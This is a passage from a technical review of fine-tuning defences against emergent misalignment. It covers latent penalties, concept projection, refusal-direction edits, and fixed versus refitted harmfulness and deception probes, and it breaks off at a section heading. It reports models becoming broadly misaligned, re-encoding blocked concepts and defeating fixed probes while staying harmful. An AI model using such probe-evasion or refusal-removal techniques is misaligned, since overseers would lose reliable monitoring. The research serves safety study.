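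Removing the pairwise information as well can delete other features and still leave nonlinear information behind. *MANCE* (2026) describes a method that first applies LEACE and then projects out the two directions along which the variances of the two classes differ most. In the four-point example, those directions are the two diagonals, so removing them would delete the whole plane, including the core feature s. Losing two dimensions matters much less in large models, but the method still needs a further step for the nonlinear information that remains.

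Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, derived an erasure that removes everything a quadratic predictor could use. They applied it to image datasets and trained new networks on the edited data. The erasure consistently slowed learning in feedforward networks, but more sophisticated architectures learned to use higher-order information about the labels that the erasure had introduced. An edit that prevents one class of probes from reading a concept can therefore make that concept easier for a network to learn in another form.

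## Fine-tuning with fixed features blocked or removed

In full-size language models, researchers have tested fixed constraints mainly on emergent misalignment. They choose the features before training, block or remove them while the model learns a narrow harmful task, and check whether broad misalignment still appears.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by praising dictators. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a broader set of 48. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the cause seems to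 be what the answers imply about their author rather than the code itself. Training on bad medical, financial or legal advice causes similar misalignment.

The size of the effect varies widely. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the flawed code with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. About 3.4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they updated all the weights on the same data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was also highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. A defence can therefore be judged only against an unprotected run on the same data, and a defence that works on one dataset may not work on another.

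### How BLOCK-EM chooses and blocks latents

Ustaomeroglu and Qu developed BLOCK-EM on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They first produced a misaligned copy by fine-tuning the model with LoRA for one epoch (one pass through the data) on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They then compared the two models using an existing SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on the output of layer 20 of 32. The selection had three stages:

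1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misalignment and measured how much each latent's average activation differed. They kept the 250 latents with the largest increases and the 250 with the largest decreases.
2. They steered with each of these latents at a fixed strength, pushing the original model towards misalignment and the misaligned model away from it. A latent's score was the rise in misalignment in the first model plus the fall in the second. They kept the best 40 from each group of 250.
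3. They varied the steering strength for each remaining latent and used the strongest setting at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. For the main experiments, they kept only latents that could both cause and reduce misalignment, and chose the 20 that reduced it most.

The steering stages are necessary because a large change in a latent's activation is poor evidence that the latent affects behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 20% of the candidate latents caused misalignment when used for steering, and the size of a latent's activation change did not predict the strength of its effect.

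The one-sided penalty introduced earlier then compares each selected latent's value z with z_base, its reference value in the frozen original model. With K⁺ for the latents that rise with misalignment and K⁻ for those that fall with it, the full formula is

L_block = E[ Σ_{K⁺} ReLU(z − z_base)² + Σ_{K⁻} ReLU(z_base − z)² ],

where E is the average over the tokens of the training answers. If a latent in K⁺ has a reference value of 2, a value of 3 costs 1, while any value up to 2 costs nothing.

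The penalty is quadratic, so it is very small for small violations. If raising a latent lowers the task loss at a constant rate g, the total loss is lowest when the latent exceeds its reference value by g/(2λ). Making λ ten times larger makes this excess ten times smaller. The penalty also leaves most of the layer unconstrained, since it restricts only 20 numbers computed from a 4,096-dimensional activation, each in one direction only.

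### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to select latents. Two language models graded the answers for severity from 1 to 5, and answers graded 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate to 40%. With λ = 10³, the rate was 21%, almost no answers were incoherent, and performance on the narrow task did not clearly drop. With λ = 10⁵, the misalignment rate was 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent.

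The latents chosen for financial advice also worked when the researchers fine-tuned on six other domains, such as health advice and vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers became 2.7 percentage points more common, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4% of its original value. This is a demanding test because the model had to keep a harmful behaviour, such as giving bad advice, in one domain without spreading it to others. Repeating the procedure on a smaller Llama model and a Qwen model gave broadly similar results.

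The choice of latents mattered. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activation had changed most reduced it only partly. Randomly swapping latents between K⁺ and K⁻ also weakened the effect, so the method does more than shrink a set of features.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu increased the number of penalised latents from 1 to 20, misalignment dropped sharply at around 13, although the three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect by themselves. One interpretation is that misalignment can shift to unpenalised latents while the set is small, even within one epoch. The drop could also occur if many latents contribute to one signal and misalignment appears only when that signal passes a threshold. A set of 42 latents gave an even better trade-off, although the paper's figures for its reduction in misalignment vary between 95% and 98%.

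Freezing layers 21 to 32 made the penalty more effective. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, while incoherence stayed close to its level without the penalty. This fits the earlier condition that a penalty on activations is secure only if the readout cannot change. Moving the penalty to the last layer made it much weaker. The steering results had suggested that a penalty at a later layer might catch more alternatives, but this experiment does not support moving it to the last one. The comparison is imperfect because the last-layer SAE came from base Llama, not the instruction-tuned version.

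### Other defences during fine-tuning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method, BLOCK-EM, with KL regularisation, which penalises differences between the output probabilities of the fine-tuned model and those of the original. For a similar reduction in misalignment, KL regularisation typically reduced performance on the narrow task more than BLOCK-EM did. BLOCK-EM also had a better trade-off than inoculation prompting and preventative steering, both of which deliberately introduce the bad behaviour during training.

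Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, which makes the model less likely to learn to do it unprompted. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) warns that targeted prompts can bring inoculated behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a small experiment by Bejjani in which the prompts that best prevented misalignment during training were also the strongest triggers for it afterwards. A low misalignment rate on a fixed set of 29 prompts would not rule out such triggers for BLOCK-EM either.

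Preventative steering adds a harmful direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the training loss is lowest when the component along this direction is 3. If steering supplies 2, the weights need to supply only 1, and the model is left with 1 when steering stops. If steering subtracts 2, the weights have to supply 5.

Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a model away from misalignment while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice can make it more misaligned. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from about 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Steering with random vectors did not raise it. Steering against a feature during training can therefore strengthen it, even though the same steering would suppress it in a finished model.

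### Misalignment returns with longer training

One epoch of BLOCK-EM training is only about 92 updates (5,900 examples, 64 per update). When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs. Some of this misalignment may already have been present after one epoch, since the rate at that point was 21% with λ = 1,000. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the model became more misaligned while satisfying the constraint on its training data.

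Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be partly true. The SAE latents may have drifted, so they no longer represent the same features. The 20 latents may cover only some of the directions at layer 20 that can cause misalignment. Or the layers after the penalty may have learned to produce misalignment from activations that would have been harmless in the original model.

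To check for drift, they measured how accurately the SAE reconstructed activations during training, and its accuracy remained high. This makes a complete change in the representation unlikely, but it does not show that every latent kept its meaning. If two features exchanged directions, the SAE would reconstruct the activations equally well, but each of their latents would respond to the other feature.

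To test whether changes in later layers were responsible, they repeated the training with layers 21 to 32 frozen. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers are not necessary for it. Since the frozen layers kept their original weights, they must already have been able to turn the new layer-20 activations into misaligned answers. The earlier layers only had to learn to produce those activations.

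Activation patching supports the same conclusion. Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the original and the misaligned model on the same text, and replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 activation at each generated token with the original model's. Misalignment fell from about 32% to zero. No answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers therefore did not produce the misalignment on their own. But the patch replaced all 4,096 dimensions, so it cannot show which directions were responsible.

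They also patched only the prompt tokens, at one layer at a time, and found that patches at earlier layers reduced misalignment more. This is weaker evidence that the problem starts early in the network, because earlier patches would tend to have larger effects regardless of where the misalignment arose. A patch at layer 5 changes the prompt information available to the generated tokens in nearly every layer, while a patch at layer 25 changes it only in the last few.

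A second search for latents provides evidence that the first set was incomplete. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the re-emerged model with the original and selected 20 latents as before. The new latents had an average steering score of 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the first set. Layer-20 latents could therefore still control the model's misalignment, although less strongly. Some of the new latents may be near-duplicates of the penalised ones, since an SAE can split one concept across several latents with similar decoder directions. The cosines between the old and new decoder directions would help to distinguish near-duplicates from latents that provide a separate route to misalignment.

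Finally, they penalised 100 latents drawn from both searches. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20, but the protection was only partly restored. The improvement may have come from penalising more latents rather than from including the rediscovered ones. In one-epoch experiments with 15 different sets, the number of latents mattered far more than which models the researchers had compared to find them. A set of 100 latents from the first search alone would have been a useful control.

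These tests do not rule out the possibility that the original 20 latents stayed low on the training data but rose on the evaluation prompts. This could have happened because the penalty applies only to tokens in the financial answers, and the evaluation uses other prompts. Measuring these latents on the evaluation prompts would show whether the misalignment had moved elsewhere.

The evidence for incomplete coverage is therefore good but not conclusive. Freezing and patching show that the misalignment passes through layer 20 and does not require changes to later layers, but not whether it uses a new direction, a near-duplicate of an old one, or an old one on inputs the penalty does not cover. The localisation tests also rely on runs of a single model, mostly on one checkpoint.

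Another attempt to use a penalty had the same result. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Chen and colleagues (2025) penalised changes along the direction for a personality trait. They reported that training pushed the model to represent the trait "using alternative directions in the activation space". The small-network theory of Fel and colleagues predicts this outcome whenever the task still rewards the blocked feature.

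### Projecting directions out during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) replaced the penalty with a projection. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes chosen directions from the activations on every forward pass during training. Unlike a penalty, the projection has no λ to adjust. After training, they switch the projection off and test the model.

The directions come from SAE latents or from a principal component analysis of how fine-tuning changes the activations. A person examines them and selects those related to misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

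Re-encoding can be useful here, because the aim is for the model to learn the narrow task through directions that do not also cause broad misalignment. The projection fails only if the model generalises as badly with the new directions as it did with the old ones.

The method depends heavily on choosing the right directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that removing the leading principal components without human selection prevented misalignment but also destroyed the intended task. Finding the directions also requires a model that fine-tuning has already made misaligned. Casademunt and colleagues reported that adding 100 benign examples to the training data worked about as well, so the method is mainly useful to developers who cannot change the data.

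*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies the subspace to remove without using a misaligned model. It gives Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct identical answers under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. The differences between the resulting activations define a subspace of at most four dimensions at each of three layers. Projecting out this subspace during fine-tuning on risky financial advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 27.5%. After a second epoch, the rate was 0.024% with the projection and 25.3% without it.

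This looks much more durable than BLOCK-EM, but the model also stopped giving the risky financial advice it had been trained to give, with the rate falling from 90% to zero. The experiment therefore does not show that the projection separates the narrow behaviour from broad misalignment. The projection might have prevented the model from adopting any harmful persona, or from learning the task in a form that survives when the projection is off. The random control was also weak, because the model uses the persona subspace much more than a random subspace of the same size.

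Switching the projection off before the test could contribute to the result. Suppose an aligned model normally has a component of −2 along the persona direction, where positive values mean misalignment. Setting this component to zero during training has the same effect as adding 2, which is a form of preventative steering. When the projection stops, the −2 returns and could suppress any misalignment the model has learned. Testing the model with the projection still on would reveal misalignment hidden this way.

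*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a better example of separation. Drake and Eberstadt removed one persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, and the model kept the narrow coding behaviour. In a model whose weights were all trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction only halved misalignment, from 21% to 10%, so a single direction did not account for all of it.

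The projection also has to act on the activations rather than on the weight updates. In the Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct experiments, blocking weight updates along the persona subspace left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. A weight update can write along other directions, and later layers can convert the result into the persona signal. An activation projection removes the signal at the layers where it applies, regardless of where the signal came from.

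Timing also mattered. When the experimenter removed the subspace during text generation in a misaligned model that Turner and colleagues had released, misalignment fell only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Either the finished model had other ways to express misalignment, or the projection was less effective at that stage.

### Fine-tuning after an edit to the weights

A developer can also remove a direction from the weights once and then release the model. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such an edit survives further training. Their edit targeted refusal, so it made the models less safe, and its failure made them safer. The same question about durability applies to an edit that removes a harmful behaviour.

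If d is the refusal direction and W is a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the edit replaces W with

W′ = W − ddᵀW.

The output of W′ has no component along d, whatever the input. Glass and colleagues applied the full edit to three Llama models. For Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, they reduced the component by different amounts in different layers to limit side effects.

They then trained all the weights with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Supervised fine-tuning used OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. RLHF rewarded the model's own answers based on scores from a separate reward model. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

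| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored much of the refusal behavior, although only about 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples contain a refusal. The recovery was largest in the two models with partial edits, but these also come from different model families, so the type of edit may not be the reason.

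The table does not show that RLHF preserves edits better than supervised fine-tuning, because the two procedures used different data, settings and numbers of updates. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing them. The supervised data contained written refusals for the model to imitate, while RLHF only gave low rewards for harmful answers, which is a sparser signal. The difference in results may come from how strongly each procedure trained the model to refuse, but the experiment did not vary the share of refusals in the training data to test this.

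A second edit gives some support to this explanation. Glass and colleagues amplified a direction for brevity, which shortened answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. After supervised fine-tuning on data that did little to counteract brevity, the average was still 69. The models differed widely, however, and SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original length.

The refusal edit remained almost intact in the weights. Across all their runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of an edit. Glass and colleagues also compared the strength with which the weights write along d at each stage:

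ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖).

A ρ of zero means the weights write along d only as strongly as they did after the edit, and a ρ of one means they have regained their original strength. For refusal, ρ averaged 0.01 after supervised fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues conclude that the models recovered refusal by working around the edit.

This conclusion may be too strong, because a small part of the original weights could carry most of the refusal signal. The vector dᵀW has one entry for each input to W. Suppose it originally had 4,096 entries of equal size, and only one of them responded to harmful requests. Restoring that entry would bring back the whole refusal signal along d, but ρ would be only 1/√4096, or about 0.016. The update would also be nearly orthogonal to the original vector, like the updates Glass and colleagues measured, which had an average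 cosine of 0.07.

Glass and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along d as along random directions. They could have tested whether refusal still depended on d by measuring the component along d on harmful requests after fine-tuning, or by removing d again. They acknowledge that they did not repeat the removal or trace the mechanism behind the recovered refusal. Their results show that refusal can return while nearly all of the edit remains, but not that it returns along another direction.

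### When harmfulness stays decodable but refusal weakens

All these constraints are meant to keep a harmful feature out of the model. A developer might instead want to preserve a useful feature, such as the model's recognition that a request is harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that preserving this recognition may not preserve the refusal behaviour that depends on it.

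They fine-tuned eight chat models from five families on ordinary data, such as general instructions, coding tasks and mathematics problems, which produced 138 models. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. For every fine-tuned model, they reused linear probes they had trained on the original model to separate harmful from harmless requests.

They applied the probes at two token positions. At the last token of the request, the original probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, even in a model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. The activations at this token had often moved considerably, but the distance between harmful and harmless requests along the probe's direction had barely changed relative to the spread of the scores.

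The other position was the last of the fixed tokens between the request and the chat model's answer. There, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the other models. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that the model then answered had moved furthest. Across all 138 models, those that kept less of the separation had generally become more compliant (the rank correlation between the share kept and the rise in compliance was −0.87).

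Refitting the linear probe raised the median separation at this position from 38% to 67%, so part of the apparent loss reflected a change in how the model encoded the difference. A nonlinear probe trained on the original model and reused unchanged retained 51%.

The near-perfect results at the request token depend partly on the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and the probe could rely on other differences between them. In models with weakened refusal, the original probe retained 84% of its separation at the request token and 46% at the later token when tested on requests from new sources. The contrast between the two positions remained, but the representation of harmfulness was less stable than the main results suggest.

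All 138 models, including those that answered most harmful requests, would have satisfied a constraint that only required the original probe to keep separating these requests at the request token. Constraining the later token instead might preserve refusal, but the probe results do not establish this because Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. The movement at that token may cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them.

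## Penalties that are updated as the representation changes

A fixed penalty becomes less effective as training moves a concept to directions that the penalty does not cover. One remedy is to locate the concept again during training and move the penalty with it. Two studies from 2026 compared fixed and updated constraints, one mainly in image classifiers and the other in language models. Updating worked much better in both studies, but in each the network also had an acceptable way to do its task without the penalised concept.

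### Birds and backgrounds

Fel and colleagues ran their image experiments on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark that places photographed birds on separate photographs of land or water. The classifier has to tell land birds from water birds. In their version, all 2,066 training birds appear on the matching background, so a classifier can get every training image right by using the bird, the background or both.

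The test set shows each of 256 new birds on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird type and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%, because it would get every land bird on water wrong. After ordinary training of all its weights, the pretrained image model DINOv2 scored 51.6%, so it relied heavily, but not exclusively, on the background.

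Fel and colleagues found the background direction by placing each of 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaging the difference between the two activations. This requires no labels for the birds, but the 128 images include the combinations missing from the training set, so a developer needs some way to produce them.

The penalty is based on how strongly the classifier's score s depends on the background direction v. The simplest version, called Gradient, is (∇s·v)², the squared rate at which s changes as the activation moves along v.

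### Refreshing the direction

When the direction stayed fixed, worst-group accuracy improved, but the network re-encoded the background along other directions. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed v from the same 128 images at regular intervals. They compared intervals of 50, 500 and 5,000 training steps, with ten runs each.

With a refresh every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% before the first refresh to about 95% after it and stayed there. With longer intervals, the classifier's dependence on the background dropped at each refresh but could grow again before the next one. Accuracy also dipped more after each refresh and went longer without improving.

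The small-network theory predicts this regrowth, because each refresh raises the task loss again. How fast the blocked concept regrows depends on the learning rate and on how much the concept would reduce the loss, so the 50-step interval is specific to this experiment.

The runs also differed in length. Each covered five refresh periods, so runs with the shortest interval, 50 steps, lasted 250 steps, and those with the longest lasted 25,000. In the toy network with a refit every 20 steps, the nonlinear encoding took over only after about 500 steps. The runs with a 50-step interval were therefore too short to rule out a similar change.

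### Not using a concept or not encoding it

Once refreshing prevents re-encoding, the form of the penalty affects how the network satisfies it. A second version, Gradient × Input, multiplies the dependence by the activation's own component along v:

(∇s·v)² (z·v)²

Here z is the activation. Suppose ∇s·v = 2 and z·v = 3. The Gradient penalty is then 4 and the Gradient × Input penalty is 36. Training can bring both penalties to zero by changing the readout so that ∇s·v is zero, and the classifier then stops using the background. But it can also bring the second penalty to zero by changing the layers that produce z so that z·v is zero, and the network then stops encoding the background along v. With a linear readout, the Gradient penalty does not depend on z, so it does not directly train those layers.

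Both outcomes occurred when Fel and colleagues penalised the last layer of DINOv2. With the Gradient version of the penalty, the average activations for the four groups moved during training but stayed apart, and the original probe's AUROC for the background remained near 1. With Gradient × Input, the averages for land and water merged within each class of bird. Worst-group accuracy was between 93% and 97.7% for every version they tested, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two outcomes.

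The erasure was partial. In a separate analysis of DINOv2 under Gradient × Input, the original probe fell to near chance, but newly trained linear and nonlinear probes fell only from 0.98 to 0.84. The same penalty left the background linearly readable in ResNet-50, an older image network. It also left the original probe at 0.98 or above when Fel and colleagues applied it at block 9 of DINOv2, an intermediate layer. The form of the penalty makes erasure possible, but whether it happens also depends on the layer and the architecture.

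In a further experiment that supports this account, Fel and colleagues multiplied the gradient that passes through z·v by a factor between 0 and 1. At low values, the background stayed as readable as after ordinary training. Above a critical value, which was lower for stronger penalties, the original probe abruptly stopped working. Setting the factor to zero removes the direct incentive to erase the concept, which helps developers who want to keep monitoring that concept.

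### LEACE during training

Fel and colleagues refitted LEACE at every training step, so their work tests very frequent updating. Unlike a penalty, LEACE edits the activations directly.

At block 9 of DINOv2, this produced the result described earlier, in which linear probes failed but a nonlinear probe still detected the background almost perfectly. The two backgrounds had the same average activation, but their activations still varied in different directions around that average. Even a nonlinear probe restricted to the two directions of greatest variation reached an AUROC of 0.84.

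A nonlinear probe can succeed after a linear erasure even without training, so the recovery of the linear probes two layers later is more informative. It suggests that the later layers decoded the background. Later layers could also use attention to copy the background back from the tokens for image patches, if the erasure covers only the token that summarises the image. Penalties on reliance worked better at this layer, with worst-group accuracies of 85.9% to 93.8%.

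When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at the last layer, the nonlinear probe failed too. But the network still computed the background. Just before the erasure, the difference of means for the background had 90% of its original length in DINOv2 and 86% in ResNet-50.

The background direction also turned towards the direction that separates the two classes of bird. The cosine between them rose from 0.04 to 0.39 in DINOv2 and from 0.14 to 0.44 in ResNet-50. Each new erasure therefore risked removing more of the information the classifier was supposed to use, as in the toy network.

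### Which directions to penalise

Updating a penalty helps only if each new estimate of the direction is accurate. In the earlier comparison, which froze DINOv2's weights and trained only the readout, using the difference-of-means direction gave worst-group accuracy about ten points higher than using a probe's direction.

The earlier example with the activation (c + n, n), where c is the concept and n is noise, shows why. A penalty on dependence along the difference of means, (1, 0), forces the readout's first weight to zero, which removes c from the output. A penalty on dependence along the best probe's direction, (1, −1), only forces the two weights to be equal. The readout (1, 1) satisfies this penalty, but its output, c + 2n, still depends on c.

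Fel and colleagues also tested a range of directions between and beyond these two. They chose the v that maximises

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

where R² is the squared correlation between the component along v and the concept, and V is the variance of that component. At γ = 0 this gives the least-squares probe, at γ = 1 the difference of means, and at very large γ the direction along which the activations vary most. Worst-group accuracy was lowest at γ = 0, at 61% to 63%. It levelled off between 1 and 2 and then declined. The difference of means is therefore one of many directions that work about equally well, with the practical advantage of being easy to compute.

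Sometimes no single direction is enough. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on 1,152 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. Every training image with a pneumothorax also showed a drain, and none of the others did. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same readout trained on balanced data.

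To find the drain without using drain labels for individual images, they trained an SAE and asked a language model to judge which of its latents marked tubes or other irrelevant cues. They used the selected latents to pair images that appeared to contain a drain with images that did not. The average difference within the pairs gave one direction, and the main ways the differences varied gave seven more. Penalising all eight worked better than penalising the first alone, whether the pairs came from the SAE or from human annotations. With the larger subspaces, several penalties matched or exceeded the accuracy from balanced data.

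The image model was frozen, so this improvement cannot come from tracking changes in its representation. The shortcut must have occupied several directions from the start. Drains differ in side, course and position, and the selected latents also included other cues, such as electrode leads and text at the edge of the image. Updating a single direction would not cover all of these at once.

The comparison with balanced data is uncertain because the test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The method also depended partly on drain labels, because the pairs came from a pool of 600 images that Fel and colleagues had balanced by diagnosis and drain status.

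### Fixed and updated probes in language models

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* most directly compares fixed and updated probes in language models. For harmfulness, Libon and colleagues started with two models that complied with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct from which they had removed the refusal direction. They fitted the first probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from an existing dataset.

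At each of 50 training steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The loss was

L = (1/|T|) Σ_t Σ_k max(0, 1 + z_k(h_t)) + β KL(p_base ‖ p_θ).

The first term is the probe penalty introduced earlier, a hinge loss that is zero when every score is at or below −1. T is the set of answer tokens, h_t is the activation at token t, and z_k is the score from probe k. The second term penalises differences between the original and trained models' next-token probabilities on a separate set of ordinary instructions. Its weight β was 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.

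Libon and colleagues mostly compared one linear probe with a set of 16 nonlinear probes. The 16 probes share a layer of ReLU features, and the set classifies a token as harmful if any probe's score is positive. An activation therefore satisfies the penalty only if it is on the harmless side of all 16 boundaries.

They also compared three ways of handling the probes during training. Fixed probes never changed. Updated probes were trained after every model update, starting from their current weights and using the new model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers. Retrained probes started from scratch each time.

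For each run, they considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's utility and selected the one with the lowest harmfulness on 100 requests. Utility is the average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. The table shows harmfulness on 40 other requests, as graded by a language model from 0 to 1.

| Model and detector | Before training | Fixed | Updated | Retrained |
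|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Updating the probes made far more difference than changing their number. Sixteen probes did better than one when Libon and colleagues updated them, but one did better than sixteen on Llama when they retrained them. A second evaluation of the updated Llama models gave scores of 0.35 and 0.13 instead of 0.22 and 0.05, so small differences in the table may be noise. On Mistral, sets of 1 to 64 nonlinear probes gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and utility.

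The improvement also held when an attacker forced the answer to begin with a compliant phrase. With 16 updated probes, harmfulness under this attack fell from 0.77 to 0.01 in Mistral and from 0.72 to 0.07 in Llama. The standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusal training intact, scored 0.59.

In Llama trained with 16 updated probes, the mathematics score rose from 0.50 to 0.56 and the instruction-following score fell from 0.58 to 0.51. These changes mostly offset each other in the utility average. Each test had only 100 questions, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

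To make the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest, Libon and colleagues trained it against probes for deception at 16 layers. They then tested whether the model, under pressure, contradicted beliefs it stated when asked plainly. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with 16 linear probes. There was little loss of utility.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the most honest checkpoint using the same 100 prompts on which they report the score. The honesty results cover only updated probes, so they do not show how much of the gain came from updating.

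Both concepts remained linearly readable. The table gives the AUROC of a new linear probe at the best layer, measured on held-out examples from the dataset used to fit the probes.

| Model and concept | Before training | After training with one updated probe | After training with 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
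| Qwen3-14B, honesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

### Why a fixed probe stops working

With fixed probes, the probe loss fell to zero while harmfulness on the 100 requests used to choose checkpoints stayed above 0.40. Libon and colleagues traced this to a shift of all the activations together. For example, a probe might score harmful answers at 2 on average and harmless ones at −2. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. The loss is then close to zero, although the two kinds of answer are as far apart as before and the model may still write both.

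Updating the probe closes this loophole. After the shift, the labelled harmful answers also score around −2, so refitting moves the boundary to about −4 and harmful answers are penalised again. The model can keep the loss low only by writing answers whose activations resemble those of the harmless examples.

A uniform shift in activations can make a fixed probe fail by changing only the zero point of its scale, while the concept stays encoded along the same direction. The failure of a fixed probe is therefore not, by itself, evidence of redundancy.

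A uniform shift can explain why the loss falls so quickly, but a rerun by Fel and colleagues suggests that the model also re-encoded the concept. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the probe used in training was fixed or refitted. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, so a uniform shift would not have changed it. A new linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

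The rerun also reproduced the main behavioural result. Harmfulness stalled at 0.53 to 0.62 with a fixed probe but fell to between 0.05 and 0.07 with a refitted one. At those lower scores, the models answered only 36% to 52% of a set of safe prompts. When Fel and colleagues required models to answer at least 80% of these prompts and keep 95% of their utility, the lowest harmfulness scores were 0.16 for Mistral and 0.19 for Llama.

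### Harmless answers to harmful requests

The models that Libon and colleagues trained with updated probes rarely refused. In the selected checkpoints, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers to harmful requests. Some answers changed the subject to something harmless. When asked how to make a bomb, for instance, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, such as a program made of placeholders, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

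The training objective helps explain this. Its hinge loss penalises harmful answers, but no term rewards refusals. Libon and colleagues had removed the refusal direction from Llama, and they gave neither model examples of refusals to imitate. The KL term encourages the model to keep answering ordinary instructions as before. An answer that keeps the form of a helpful reply but changes its subject satisfies both terms.

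A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text, which receives a low harmfulness score because it gives no harmful help. Mistral's score of 0.01 therefore does not mean that it handled the requests well. After the honesty training, by contrast, the answers remained coherent and relevant.

One advantage of the missing refusals was that the training was harder to undo. Libon and colleagues tried to undo it by removing each model's refusal direction. This raised the harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed that of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. The models trained with retrained probes were less resistant, with increases of 0.18 to 0.22 in three of four cases.

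### Limits of updating

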